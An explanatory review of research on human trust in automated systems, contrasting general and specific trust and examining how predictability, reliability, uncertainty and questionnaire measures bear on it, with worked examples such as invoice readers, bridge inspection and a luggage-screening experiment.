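# General and specific trust in automated systems, and how predictability and uncertainty affect each

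## What makes trust in an automated system general or specific

Trust in automation is a person's attitude that an automated system will help them reach a goal, when they cannot be sure it will and could lose something if it does not. Automation here means any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, such as an aircraft's autopilot, a scanner that marks suspicious shapes in luggage, or a chatbot. Most research on trust in automation comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. General trust is trust in automated systems as a class, or in a broad kind of them such as artificial intelligence. Specific trust is trust in one identified system, or in one part of it. A person may have little general trust in AI but high specific trust in one navigation app.

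Both too much trust in automation and too little have done damage. In their influential review *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See describe Airbus A320 pilots who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Human-factors researchers call this kind of rejection disuse, and they call overreliance misuse.

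### Trust, belief and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". More than twenty years later, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the most cited definitions of trust in AI.

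The most important word in Lee and See's definition of trust is "attitude". They draw on a model by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Suppose a ship's officer believes, from experience, that the position display has been right on fifty voyages. Her confidence in the display is trust, her plan to steer by it tonight is an intention, and steering by it is reliance. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. She may trust an automatic system but leave it off because setting it up takes longer than doing the job by hand, or she may distrust it but use it because everything else on the bridge has failed.

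Other definitions treat trust as an intention. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition, the most widely used for trust between people, describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Some writers instead define trust as a behaviour. Lee and See object that this would attribute to trust the effects of workload, self-confidence and time pressure, which also change what people do.

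Studies still often treat use of a system as trust in it. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticise studies that measure how much machine-written code programmers accept and call the result trust, although many developers use these assistants while distrusting their accuracy. Many people outside programming also use AI without trusting it. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries in which 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural experiment in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but then changed their judgements about equally after advice from either.

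A high trust rating does not show that someone relies on a system wisely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that instead examined whether people accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, case by case. Someone who accepts all the advice of a highly accurate system will score well on most tasks without distinguishing good advice from bad.

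Psychologists who study trust in machines measure the attitudes people actually take towards them. Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine, since a machine has no goodwill and cannot betray. They may be right about the concept of trust, but their argument does not settle what attitudes people have.

### A lasting trait or a broad object

"General" and "specific" mix two distinctions. The first is how stable trust is. It can be a trait, as when some people remain readier to trust than others for years, or a state that last week's experience has changed. The second is what a person trusts, which can be automation as a whole, one make of autopilot, or only that autopilot's altitude-hold mode.

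A person's general tendency to trust can be measured. Lee and See report that when people answered the psychologist Julian Rotter's questionnaire on trust in others twice, seven months apart, their two sets of scores correlated at .56. The tendency is therefore stable but leaves a good deal of room for the influence of experience. In work on automation, researchers call it dispositional trust or propensity to trust, and it is one of the three layers in Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir's model.

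Writers can go wrong by assuming that trust in a broad class of systems is a stable trait and trust in a particular system is a temporary state. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a paper on public trust in AI in China, defines propensity as a generalised disposition towards a whole category of actors or technologies. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment with dermatologists, treats the propensity to trust technology as a fixed trait. Together, these descriptions suggest that an attitude to a whole class of machines must also be permanent.

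A person's general trust in automated systems can change while their trust in a specific system stays the same. A nurse might read in spring that an AI system drafts excellent discharge letters, and in autumn that another has invented a drug dose. Her opinion of AI goes up and then down. Meanwhile, she dictates her notes, as she has for six years, to a speech-recognition program that handles ordinary sentences well but gets the names of medicines wrong. Her trust in that program has not changed since the first winter.

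Surveys show that both general and specific trust can change over time. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants' ratings of how reliable AI is rose from wave to wave across three waves. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Their trust in Copilot tended to rise just after they had used it and to fall after extended use. Because general trust can change, it is safer to use "general" for trust in a broad class of systems and "dispositional" for a person's lasting tendency to trust.

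Whether trust counts as general or specific depends on what it is compared with. Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, asked 923 Swiss adults about trust in strangers, which they called general, and trust in AI, which they called specific. They did not ask about any particular AI system, so a human-factors psychologist would call this trust in AI general as well.

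Lee and See concluded that general and specific trust are not reliably related. They drew on a 1997 study by Couch and Jones, who separated trust in people at large from trust in one's social network and trust in a partner. Because the study was about people, Lee and See applied it to machines by analogy, and later work on people partly contradicts their conclusion. Newton and Zmerli, in *Three forms of trust and their association*, found strong positive links between particular and general social trust in the World Values Survey of 2005–07.

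The links look weaker for AI. Michel and Siegrist found that people who trusted strangers more trusted AI very slightly less. *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* (2026) found that people's broad trust in AI correlated closely with their positive attitudes to it (.635), but not significantly with how far a ChatGPT label changed their acceptance of an answer. The analysis was exploratory, and it measured acceptance, which is a behaviour, so the missing link may be between trust and reliance rather than between general and specific trust. Clearer evidence comes from a global survey of 48,340 people, which Everett and colleagues also discuss and which is evidently the source of the 46% figure. Respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI in personnel management, and a single figure for "trust in AI" averages over such differences.

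Lee and See also offered a more modest account, which they attributed to Sitkin and Roth (1993), that general and specific trust may differ only in level of detail. *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust* is about organisations. It separates confidence that someone will perform a given task from a sense that they share one's values, and argues that contracts and formal rules can address only the former. These are different grounds for trust as well as different levels of it, so the paper supports Lee and See's account only in part. The account still suits machines, because automation has levels. An altitude-hold mode is part of an autopilot, which is part of the cockpit's automation, and a pilot may have good information about one of these levels and almost none about the next.

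### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Whatever its object, trust can fit that object well or badly. Lee and See describe the fit in three ways.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. A driver overtrusts a parking aid if she expects it to detect every obstacle when it misses low bollards. She undertrusts it if she ignores its warnings even though nearly all of them are correct.

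Resolution is how precisely a user's trust reflects differences in capability. Suppose three translation programs get 60%, 75% and 90% of sentences right, and a user expects 73%, 75% and 77%. His expectations are correct on average but nearly useless for choosing among the programs, because they differ by only four points while the programs' actual accuracy differs by thirty.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. A pilot with high functional specificity trusts an autopilot's altitude hold but monitors its approach mode closely if that is where the faults are, while a pilot with low functional specificity judges both by one overall impression of the autopilot. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in the system's performance over time. If a driver's lane-keeping camera works poorly in heavy rain, her trust is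 temporally specific when it drops as the downpour starts and recovers as the weather clears. If she knows only how well the camera works on average over the year, she will trust it too much in the rain and too little on a clear day.

Temporal specificity has a mathematical form. Lee and See report a time-series analysis by Lee and Moray in which a first-order differential equation described how trust changes. In its simplest version, if x is present trust and c the level that the system's present capability warrants, then

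dx/dt = (c − x)/τ

where τ is the time constant. Trust closes about 63% of the gap in one time constant and 95% in three, so a small τ means high temporal specificity. The fitted equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. When τ is large, trust lags behind the machine, and people may go on avoiding a system after its repair or using it after it has begun to fail.

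### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is the share of cases in which a system performs correctly. Calibrating trust to that percentage is not enough, because it doesn't show which cases go wrong. Predictability is how well the user can anticipate what the system will do, including its failures.

Suppose two aids read invoices, and each is right 80 times in 100. Aid A fails at random. Aid B fails only on handwritten invoices, which make up 20 of every 100. A clerk who reads any invoice correctly nine times in ten has time to do 20 by hand. With B, she does the handwritten ones, gets 18 right, and accepts B's readings of the other 80, which are all correct, for a total of 98. With A, she can only pick 20 at random. She gets 18 of those right and accepts A's readings of the other 80, of which about 64 are correct, for a total of about 82. She therefore makes about nine times as many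 errors with A as with B, although the aids are equally reliable and she puts in the same effort.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same complaint about tests of AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks on their own: accuracy alone cannot separate predictable failure from random failure at the same rate. Among their alternatives is a score for outcome consistency. It runs each task several times, takes the share p of successful runs, computes (2p − 1)², and averages over tasks. If aid A has an 80% chance on every invoice each time, it scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. Aid B always succeeds or always fails on a given invoice and scores 1. (Their vocabulary differs from the one used here. "Reliability" is their umbrella term, and their "predictability" concerns whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results.)

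A user may be unable to predict even a consistent system, because predictability depends on what the user knows as well as on how the machine behaves. The 2021 paper *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* describes a study in which researchers built game-playing AIs with deliberate flaws. One AI stopped fighting whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. It followed this rule consistently, but hardly anyone would guess it. Participants who understood such a rule could position their own units to draw the enemy out of the quadrant and keep the AI fighting.

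The predictability of a fault affects trust, apart from any effect on performance. Lee and See found across several experiments that a fault's predictability affected trust as much as its size did. A small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant error. People even relied on automation they knew to be faulty, provided they had learned of the fault beforehand.

### What the user cannot know

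Lee and See's definition of trust requires uncertainty, which can have several sources. One is the task itself. Nobody can say for certain whether it will rain in ten days, however good the instruments, so even a sound forecasting system will sometimes be wrong.

Uncertainty about the system arises even when the task has a clear answer. Any specialist might see the fracture on an X-ray, but the person using a diagnostic aid still does not know whether the aid will find it. Experience reduces this uncertainty. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats what a user learns as a mental model of which inputs the AI will get right and which it will not. The clerk using Aid B has a model with one rule, that the aid will get handwriting wrong.

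The clerk's model of the system can go out of date, leaving her unsure whether the system has changed. Suppose an update lets aid B read handwriting but makes it fail on 15 typed invoices in foreign currencies. Unaware of the update, the clerk still does the handwritten invoices herself and accepts the rest, so her total falls from 98 correct to 83 even though the aid's reliability has risen from 80% to 85%. A single error raises a similar doubt, because it may be a passing failure or the first sign of a permanent one. Lee and See call these acute and chronic failures. Trust recovers after an acute failure, but a chronic one keeps lowering it until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

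Predictability supports trust, and the questionnaire for the Copilot students even included knowing what the tool would do next as part of trusting it. But trust matters only when something is uncertain, and Lee and See observe that it matters less in stable, well-structured settings. A clerk who could foresee every output of her aid would not need to trust it. Baltes and colleagues summarise a similar argument from some philosophers, who hold that a person who monitors someone can be disappointed by them but not betrayed.

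Real users seldom reach that point. The clerk knows where aid B fails, but she has to assume that it will keep reading typed invoices correctly tomorrow and after the next update. Its record supports that assumption but doesn't guarantee it. Experiments can test how much of this remaining doubt people will tolerate, and whether a failure lowers their trust in one aid or in automation generally.

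## Hoff and Bashir's three layers of trust

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir built their model to organize the findings of a decade of experiments. Their 2015 review, *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*, covered research published from January 2002 to June 2013. It included only papers in which people interacted with an automated system to achieve a goal and researchers measured how some other variable related to trust, or to a behaviour connected with trust. 101 papers, containing 127 eligible studies, met both criteria.

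These rules affect which conclusions the model can support. Requiring interaction with a system excluded opinion surveys, in which people rate machines they may never have used, so the review is better evidence about trust in particular systems than about public attitudes to automation. The other rule allowed studies that measured only behaviour, which indicates reliance rather than trust itself.

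Hoff and Bashir sorted the variables into three layers, according to whether trust varied with the person, the situation or what the person knew about the system. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, trace a similar division back through Lee and See to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's work on trust between people. The older models treat person, context and machine as influences on a single attitude, whereas Hoff and Bashir treat the layers as different forms of trust that together influence reliance.

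| Layer | Where the variation comes from | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | Lasting characteristics of the person | Culture, age, gender, personality |
| Situational, external | The task and its surroundings | Type and complexity of the system, task difficulty, workload, perceived risks and benefits, organisational setting, framing of the task |
| Situational, internal | The person's present state | Self-confidence, expertise in the subject, mood, attentional capacity |
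| Learned, initial | Knowledge before use | Attitudes and expectations, reputation of the system or brand, experience with it or with similar technology, understanding of it |
| Learned, dynamic | The system's performance during use | Reliability, validity, predictability, dependability, usefulness, and the timing, difficulty and type of errors |

### Person and situation

The evidence on the four sources of dispositional trust is uneven. On personality, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports that extroverts are more likely to trust automation and neurotic people are less likely to.

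The evidence on age is less clear. *Remotely seeing is believing* (Jin, Xiao and Hyde, 2026) cites survey evidence that younger adults are more accepting of self-driving cars. It also cites experimental work that found no overall effect of age on trust in automated vehicles, and in which older adults, if anything, kept higher trust after a failure. These findings can both be true, because a survey about self-driving cars measures an attitude to a class of machines, while an experiment with a failing vehicle measures a response to one of them. Age may affect the general attitude without having much effect on the response to a particular vehicle.

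Situational trust can change within an hour, even if the person's character and the machine stay the same. Hoff and Bashir separate its external sources, such as workload and risk, from internal ones, such as mood and self-confidence. An accountant may trust a tax program more when working on foreign income, which she knows poorly, than on wages, which she knows well. Her expertise counts as an internal situational factor because it varies with the task.

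Some circumstances change reliance without changing trust. These circumstances, which Hoff and Bashir list separately, include the time available, the effort of engaging the system and the alternatives to using it.

### Where predictability and errors belong

Hoff and Bashir place predictability in the dynamic part of learned trust, among the aspects of a system's performance. By reliability they mean the consistency of a system's functions, and by validity how well it performs the intended task. Most experimenters use "reliability" for the share of cases a system gets right, which partly overlaps with both. Hoff and Bashir use predictability in its usual sense, and dependability to refer to how often the system breaks down or shows error messages.

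Lee and See grouped reliability, accuracy and predictability under the heading of performance, but research on trust between people gives some reason to separate them. McGrath and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Breuer and colleagues, who combined earlier research with interviews and found that predictability contributes to how trustworthy a person seems, separately from ability. For example, people can plan around a colleague who is always twenty minutes late because his lateness is predictable, even though he is not punctual.

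In the model, the effect of an error on trust also depends on its timing, its type and the difficulty of the task. An early error tends to lower trust more than one that occurs after the user has seen the system succeed many times. Failure on a task that looks easy lowers trust more than failure on a hard one, because the user takes it as a sign that the system lacks basic competence. After many false alarms, people stop responding to the alarm, while misses make them less willing to assume that there is no problem when the alarm is silent.

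Uncertainty, by contrast, spans more than one layer of the model. Task difficulty, complexity and risk are external factors in situational trust, while a poor understanding of the system belongs to initial learned trust. An experimenter who makes a task more uncertain may therefore change more than one layer at once.

Trust and reliance affect each other in a loop. People's prior beliefs shape how they first use a system. How they use it and how well it performs determine the results, which change their dynamic learned trust and so their next decision about whether to rely on it. Someone who switches a system off after its first error may never see the successes that would have restored her trust.

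Learned trust can also change when people watch a system without relying on it. Jin and colleagues showed about 80 people a half-hour video of self-driving cars that either drove well or made mistakes such as turning into traffic. Scores on an 18-item questionnaire about learned trust rose after good driving and fell after bad. The change was statistically significant in three of the four groups, but not in one that had watched good driving. Participants could read one another's comments as they watched, so they may have influenced each other's scores.

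### One user, from first hearing to first error

Suppose Ines inspects concrete bridges, and her firm has bought a program that marks cracks in drone photographs. She tends to trust machines, and this general tendency is her dispositional trust. She has never seen this program, but a friend at another firm praises it, which raises her initial learned trust. Her memory of an older crack-finding program that mistook shadows for damage lowers it.

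*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), a paper on automation in spaceflight, describes two influences on Ines's trust. A machine's good reputation can raise initial trust, while experts in the process it has taken over may trust it less. Ines is one of those experts, since she has inspected bridges for twenty years and can recognize a crack herself.

On Monday she has 600 photographs to check by Friday. Largely because of the deadline, she decides to examine every photograph in which the program marks a crack but only a sample of those it passes as clean. The same paper notes that operators under a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it. A researcher who measured Ines's trust by counting the photographs she skipped would therefore overestimate it.

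The program marks 40 photographs on Monday. Ines finds real cracks in 38 of them and water stains in the other two. A new inspector would also have mistaken the stains for cracks, and Ines now knows to expect this error from the program. Her trust rises a little despite the errors, partly because the program has become more predictable to her.

On Tuesday, Ines's sample of the photographs that the program passed includes one with a crack as wide as a pencil, in good light. In Hoff and Bashir's model, it matters that this error is early, that it is a miss, and that anyone could have judged the photograph. Ines therefore rechecks all the photographs that the program passed, but she still takes its marks seriously because nearly all of them were right.

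If the crack had been in a photograph outside her sample, Ines's trust would not have changed. Dynamic learned trust depends on the errors a person notices, which may be far fewer than the errors a system makes. Tuesday's events also don't show what she now thinks of automation in general. She may blame only this program, or she may decide that AI is not ready for bridge inspection.

### How researchers measure the layers

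*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) found thirty kinds of trust measure in use, including questionnaires, behaviour such as checking a machine's work, and bodily signals such as heart rate. The most common method was a questionnaire that researchers wrote for their own study, often with one question. Three published questionnaires matter most for distinguishing general trust from specific trust.

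The propensity-to-trust scale, which Stephanie Merritt and colleagues published in 2013, measures dispositional trust. People rate how much they agree with six statements about machines in general, such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to". Agreeing with one of the statements, "For the most part I distrust machines", indicates low trust, so researchers reverse its score before averaging the scores.

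The checklist that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000 has twelve statements about "the system", which people rate from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, and seven express trust. Researchers also call it the Trust in Automation Scale, so it is easy to confuse with Moritz Körber's 2019 Trust in Automation questionnaire, known as TiA. Körber's has 19 items, with separate subscales for factors such as competence, familiarity and the developers' intentions. One subscale covers understanding and predictability together, and another covers propensity to trust.

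Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024) used two of these instruments together in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*. They gave 97 students with no programming background an AI system that translated plain-language questions into database queries, and asked them to judge whether each of 30 answers was correct; only 17 were. Before starting, the students filled in the propensity scale to measure dispositional trust and Jian's checklist to measure learned trust. The two sets of scores correlated at .42, so propensity accounted for about 18% of the variance in trust in this system (.42 squared).

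The students' checklist scores were lower after the 30 questions. Rai and colleagues didn't repeat the six-question propensity scale, so we don't know whether the students' trust in machines in general also fell.

None of the three questionnaires isolates situational trust. Jin and colleagues tried to capture it by pausing their videos every five minutes for viewers to choose an emotion, and at three points for them to write an answer. But the written questions were about how well the system did its job, how easy it was to understand and whether its designers had people's safety in mind. Viewers' answers would seem to reflect what they had learned about the system from the video at least as much as their circumstances at the time. Situational trust is easier to study by changing the situation, for instance by doubling the workload while keeping the system's performance the same.

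### The 2025 validation

For many years researchers used Jian's checklist with little evidence about how well it worked. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, point out that the checklist's developers tested single words but published whole statements, without reporting how they turned the words into statements. According to the database's review of Körber's questionnaire, *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), Körber added two items after he had finished the analysis, so his checks don't cover them.

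McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, then tested the checklist much more fully. Each of 270 American adults read a description of a self-driving car, an assistant that helped choose a mobile phone plan, or an app that diagnosed illness. Half read about a version that performed well and half about one that performed badly. Average checklist scores for the good and bad versions differed by between 1.6 and 1.9 standard deviations, a very large gap. In another study of 270 people, the descriptions varied the system's integrity, meaning whether it acted fairly and in line with the user's goals, and scores again differed between the good and bad versions.

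The scores were also associated with people's intentions to use each system. After the researchers added the scores to a statistical model that already included age, education, gender, propensity and the version described, the model explained more than 70% of the variation in those intentions.

McGrath and colleagues selected three of the twelve statements, on confidence in the system, its reliability and whether one can trust it. They then gave either this short form or the full checklist to another 362 people, and the two versions performed similarly. The short form is useful for studying errors because people are unlikely to answer twelve questions after every failure. Researchers have therefore tended to give the full checklist only at the end of a task, when the response to any one error has had time to fade.

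Participants in the study read about systems but never used them, and they reported intentions rather than acting on them. The study therefore supports the checklist only as a measure of what Hoff and Bashir call initial learned trust. The drop in scores among Rai and colleagues' students after a run of wrong answers is encouraging evidence that the checklist also measures dynamic trust, but that study had no comparison group using a better system. Jin and colleagues cite evidence that the checklist is biased towards positive answers, so comparing two groups who answered the same questions is safer than claiming that people "trust" a system because they scored above the midpoint.

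### When a general scale stands in for a specific one

If a researcher gave Ines only the propensity scale, once on Monday morning and again after she found the missed crack, she would agree both times that she usually trusts machines until there is a reason not to. The researcher would see no change and conclude that an early miss on an easy case does no harm to trust, even though Ines was rechecking several hundred photographs because she trusted the system less.

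Data from McGrath, Lack and colleagues suggest that a general trust score is a poor substitute for a measure of specific trust when a system performs badly, which is when the substitution matters most. In their study of good and bad performance, people's propensity to trust machines correlated consistently with trust in the system only when it performed well. They suggest that other expectations may shape trust when it performs badly, such as the belief that a machine either works perfectly or is useless. The pattern was less clear when they varied integrity, where propensity was related to trust in all the applications, so it may be particular to failures of competence.

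People's tendency to trust other people was an even worse substitute, because it was mostly unrelated to their trust in the systems. Yet models of trust in automation often include a general propensity to trust without specifying whether it concerns humans or machines.

A scale can measure either general or specific trust with the same wording. In *Towards the development of an Inter-Cultural Scale to Measure Trust in Automation* (2014), Chien, Semnani-Azad and colleagues complained that Jian's checklist measures trust in the abstract, without reference to an actual system. McGrath, Lack and colleagues describe it as a measure of trust in specific systems. Both descriptions can be right, because the items refer to "the system" and the researcher decides what that is. The same twelve statements measure specific trust if the instructions name one crack-finding program, and general trust if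 they name "AI".

Chien and colleagues also tested which statements people can answer about automation in general. They gave 45 people 110 statements and let them reply that they had too little information. If more than one person gave that reply, the researchers classed the statement as specific, meaning that it needed a named system. They also classed seven others as specific because a high share of the answers were neutral. This left 70 general statements and 40 specific ones. The exact split means little, since two people out of 45 could move a statement from one list to the other, but the exercise revealed a difficulty in asking about automation in general. People who must rate "automation" have to think of an example, and one may think of a cash machine while another thinks of a chatbot.

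Scales that mix general and specific items cause a milder version of this problem. Three of Körber's 19 items concern propensity to trust, and some researchers average all 19 into one score. If a fault lowers only the other 16 answers, by one point each, the average falls by about 0.84 points instead of 1. A study that used only general items would record no fall. The error from averaging is small, and researchers can avoid it by reporting the subscales separately.

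### What the model leaves open

Hoff and Bashir's model identifies factors that may affect trust, but it has no weights or equations. Suppose two people rate their trust in a new system at 80 and 60 out of 100, and the difference is due entirely to disposition. The system then makes a bad mistake. Both people might lose 20 points, which would preserve the gap. Both might drop to 45 because the failure outweighs their difference in disposition. Or the more trusting person might feel let down and fall to 40, while the warier person falls only to 50. The model is compatible with all three outcomes, so none of them would be evidence against it.

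By comparison, Lee and Moray's time-series equation for operators' trust had a definite rate of change that data could contradict. Models that treat trust as Bayesian updating, in which each success or failure revises an estimate of the system's reliability, can be refuted in the same way. Kohn and colleagues make the related complaint that neither Hoff and Bashir nor Lee and See tied their concepts to particular measures, which leaves researchers unsure what to measure when testing a hypothesis drawn from either theory.

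The model is particularly weak on how trust changes over time. Kohn and colleagues report that propensity matters less as people gain experience with a system, but Hoff and Bashir don't say how quickly one layer gives way to another, and the experiments available to them were unlikely to supply a rate. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that most earlier researchers measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. They identified more than two dozen factors that affect trust but learned little about how it changes from moment to moment. Much of the evidence for the dynamic layer therefore came from measuring trust only once per experiment.

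Hoff and Bashir wanted to organise existing findings, not predict anyone's trust score. They offered the result as a guide for further research, training and system design. For example, a designer who reads their list of error types will think to ask whether users can tell a false alarm from a miss.

There is also reason to doubt that one set of weights would suit every technology. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues compare two meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of many others. In the 2011 meta-analysis on robots, trust depended mainly on characteristics of the robot, while those of the person and the surroundings had minimal influence. In the 2021 meta-analysis on AI, people's expertise, culture and gender mattered a good deal, and so did the level of risk. Had Hoff and Bashir averaged their 127 studies into one equation, it would probably have fitted no single technology well. This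 is a convincing defence of the model's form, but it also means that the model can't show that a given factor matters in a given case. That evidence has to come from the experiments.

The reply is less help in settling where general trust ends and specific trust begins. Hoff and Bashir put experience with similar technology under initial learned trust, along with experience of the system itself. Ines's memory of the old crack-finding program belongs there because it is learned and so not part of her disposition. But it concerns a kind of program rather than the one on her desk. If she had used five such programs and found them all poor, she would have a low opinion of crack-finding software as a class. That is general trust by any ordinary definition, but it would still fall under learned trust in the model.

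The same difficulty affects the questionnaires. If a person who has used bad software for ten years reports on the propensity scale that she distrusts machines, her answer may reflect her temperament or her experience. Jin and colleagues allow for this when they describe dispositional trust as persistent but open to influence from long experience. Researchers cannot separate temperament from experience using a single score taken at the start of an experiment, even if they assume the score is stable.

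## Luggage screening: what a general tendency to trust predicts

If a general tendency to trust machines matters, it should help predict how someone will treat a particular machine. In *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008), the psychologists Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen separated this tendency, called dispositional trust, from history-based trust, which a person develops by using one machine and seeing how it performs. History-based trust is close to what Hoff and Bashir later called dynamic learned trust. According to a summary of the result in *Do you still trust me?* (2020), by Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, dispositional trust influenced how trustworthy people found an automated system before they used it, but not after long exposure to it.

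An earlier master's thesis, Drzakowski's *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (2005), gives detailed figures. It used the same luggage-screening task and automated aid, and probably describes the same experiment at an earlier stage.

### The task and the detector

In Drzakowski's study, 253 undergraduates, with an average age of 19, looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of suitcases. They had 20 minutes to get through as many of 120 images as they could, and 30% of the bags held a weapon. For each bag, they chose whether to search it or clear it. An "Automatic Weapons Detector" could scan the bag for five seconds and recommend one or the other, but the student made the final decision.

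Participants earned 100 points for finding a weapon and lost 100 for missing one. They earned 25 for clearing a harmless bag and lost 25 for searching one. They also lost 10 points per minute. The top scorer in each condition won $50.

The detector came in two versions. The better one was right 85% of the time, and Drzakowski told students that it never broke down and would always give the same answer about the same bag. The worse one was right 65% of the time, might give different answers about the same bag, and showed error messages on about a quarter of bags. Since reliability, predictability and breakdowns changed together, the experiment can't show which of them affected trust.

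Students first filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation. They then practised without the detector, read a description of it, watched it work for a minute and rated their trust in it. They rated their trust again after the 20 minutes. At the first trust rating, they therefore already knew something about the detector but had not used it.

Students who could choose when to use the detector did so for only a small share of their bags, and eighteen never used it. Drzakowski responded by making it scan every bag automatically for about half the sample. Students who left the worse detector off may have noticed that it was little help. If it erred equally often on bags with and without weapons, a bag it cleared would still have had a 19% chance of holding a weapon, and under this scoring, searching a bag raised the expected score whenever that chance was above 20%. Following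 every recommendation would have earned about 14 points a bag, before the cost of the time, compared with 12.5 for searching every bag without looking at the image. Following the better detector would have earned about 33.

### Trust before and after use

Dispositional trust predicted students' trust in the detector weakly before the task and hardly at all after it. Drzakowski measured dispositional trust with a scale of "complacency potential", which she treated as general trust in machines. Scores on the scale correlated at .23 with trust in the detector before the task, accounting for about 5% of the variance. A student one standard deviation above average on the scale would be expected to rate the detector only 0.14 points above average on a 1-to-5 scale. After the task, the correlation was close to zero (−.02 in the thesis's text and .07 in its table).

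The scale's internal consistency, which shows how well its items agree with one another, was only .65 in this sample. This is unlikely to explain the drop, because the same scores went into both correlations and a noisy scale would have weakened the first as well. The ratings also varied about as much after the task (standard deviation 0.61) as before it (0.63), so extra variation did not hide an unchanged effect of disposition. A change of questions is harder to rule out, because the later questionnaire asked about the detector's predictability, dependability, competence and responsibility, and about faith in it, while the earlier one used other items. With 253 people, the true correlation after use could also still be about .1.

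Experience with the detector is nevertheless the most likely cause. Trust before the task correlated with trust after it at .52 among students who could choose whether to use the detector, and at .35 among those who saw its result for every bag. Initial trust seems to have influenced later trust less when people had more evidence, although a difference this size could be due to chance.

Disposition was an even weaker predictor of whether students caught the detector's mistakes. In the group that had to use the detector, complacency potential correlated at −.06 with the share of wrong recommendations that students correctly rejected, and at .00 with how often they disagreed overall. Drzakowski found that disposition was more closely related to disagreement in the second half of the task than in the first, the opposite of what we would expect if disposition mattered only at first. Either students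 adjusted their view of the detector during the one-minute demonstration, or scores on the scale were never related to checking.

Specific trust predicted behaviour much better. Students who trusted the detector more after the task had used it more when they had the choice (a standardised coefficient of .39) and had correctly rejected fewer of its errors when they had no choice (−.36). It is uncertain whether trust caused this behaviour, because someone who notices many errors will trust a detector less. Trust measured before the task avoids this problem. It also predicted use (.32), but it did not significantly predict the rejection of errors.

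### People who trust automation and still catch its failures

The scale Drzakowski used came from research on pilots. Accident investigators had long blamed some crashes on complacency, meaning that crews stopped checking a system because they assumed all was well. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tried to measure the attitudes that might lead to it. They asked 139 students whether they agreed with statements about everyday devices, such as that they would feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller, or would choose computer-aided laser surgery to remove a tumour. Sixteen statements counted towards the score. When 44 of the students answered again three months later, their two scores correlated at .87, so the scale measured something fairly stable.

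The researchers distinguished this potential from complacent behaviour. A pilot may skip an item on the take-off checklist for years without harm. The habit causes harm only if that item is faulty and bad weather or fatigue keeps her from noticing. In their account, trusting attitudes lead to missed failures only in combination with such conditions.

Singh et al. (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, looked for the link in a flight simulation. Twenty-four non-pilots kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants also had to catch the malfunctions that the automation missed. The automation's reliability either stayed constant or varied over time.

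*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a companion experiment from the same laboratory. The automation corrected a constant 56.25% of malfunctions for one group and a constant 87.5% for another, and for a third group it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. People monitored worse when the rate was constant, whether it was high or low, and they had begun to miss failures after only 20 minutes. With a steady rate, they seem to have believed they already knew what the machine would do, even when it was missing almost half the malfunctions. Singh et al. likewise found that people caught fewer failures under constant reliability.

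Lee and See report that under constant reliability, people high in complacency potential detected more of the automation's failures (53.4%) than people low in it (18.7%), although one would expect the people who trust automation most to do worst under these conditions.

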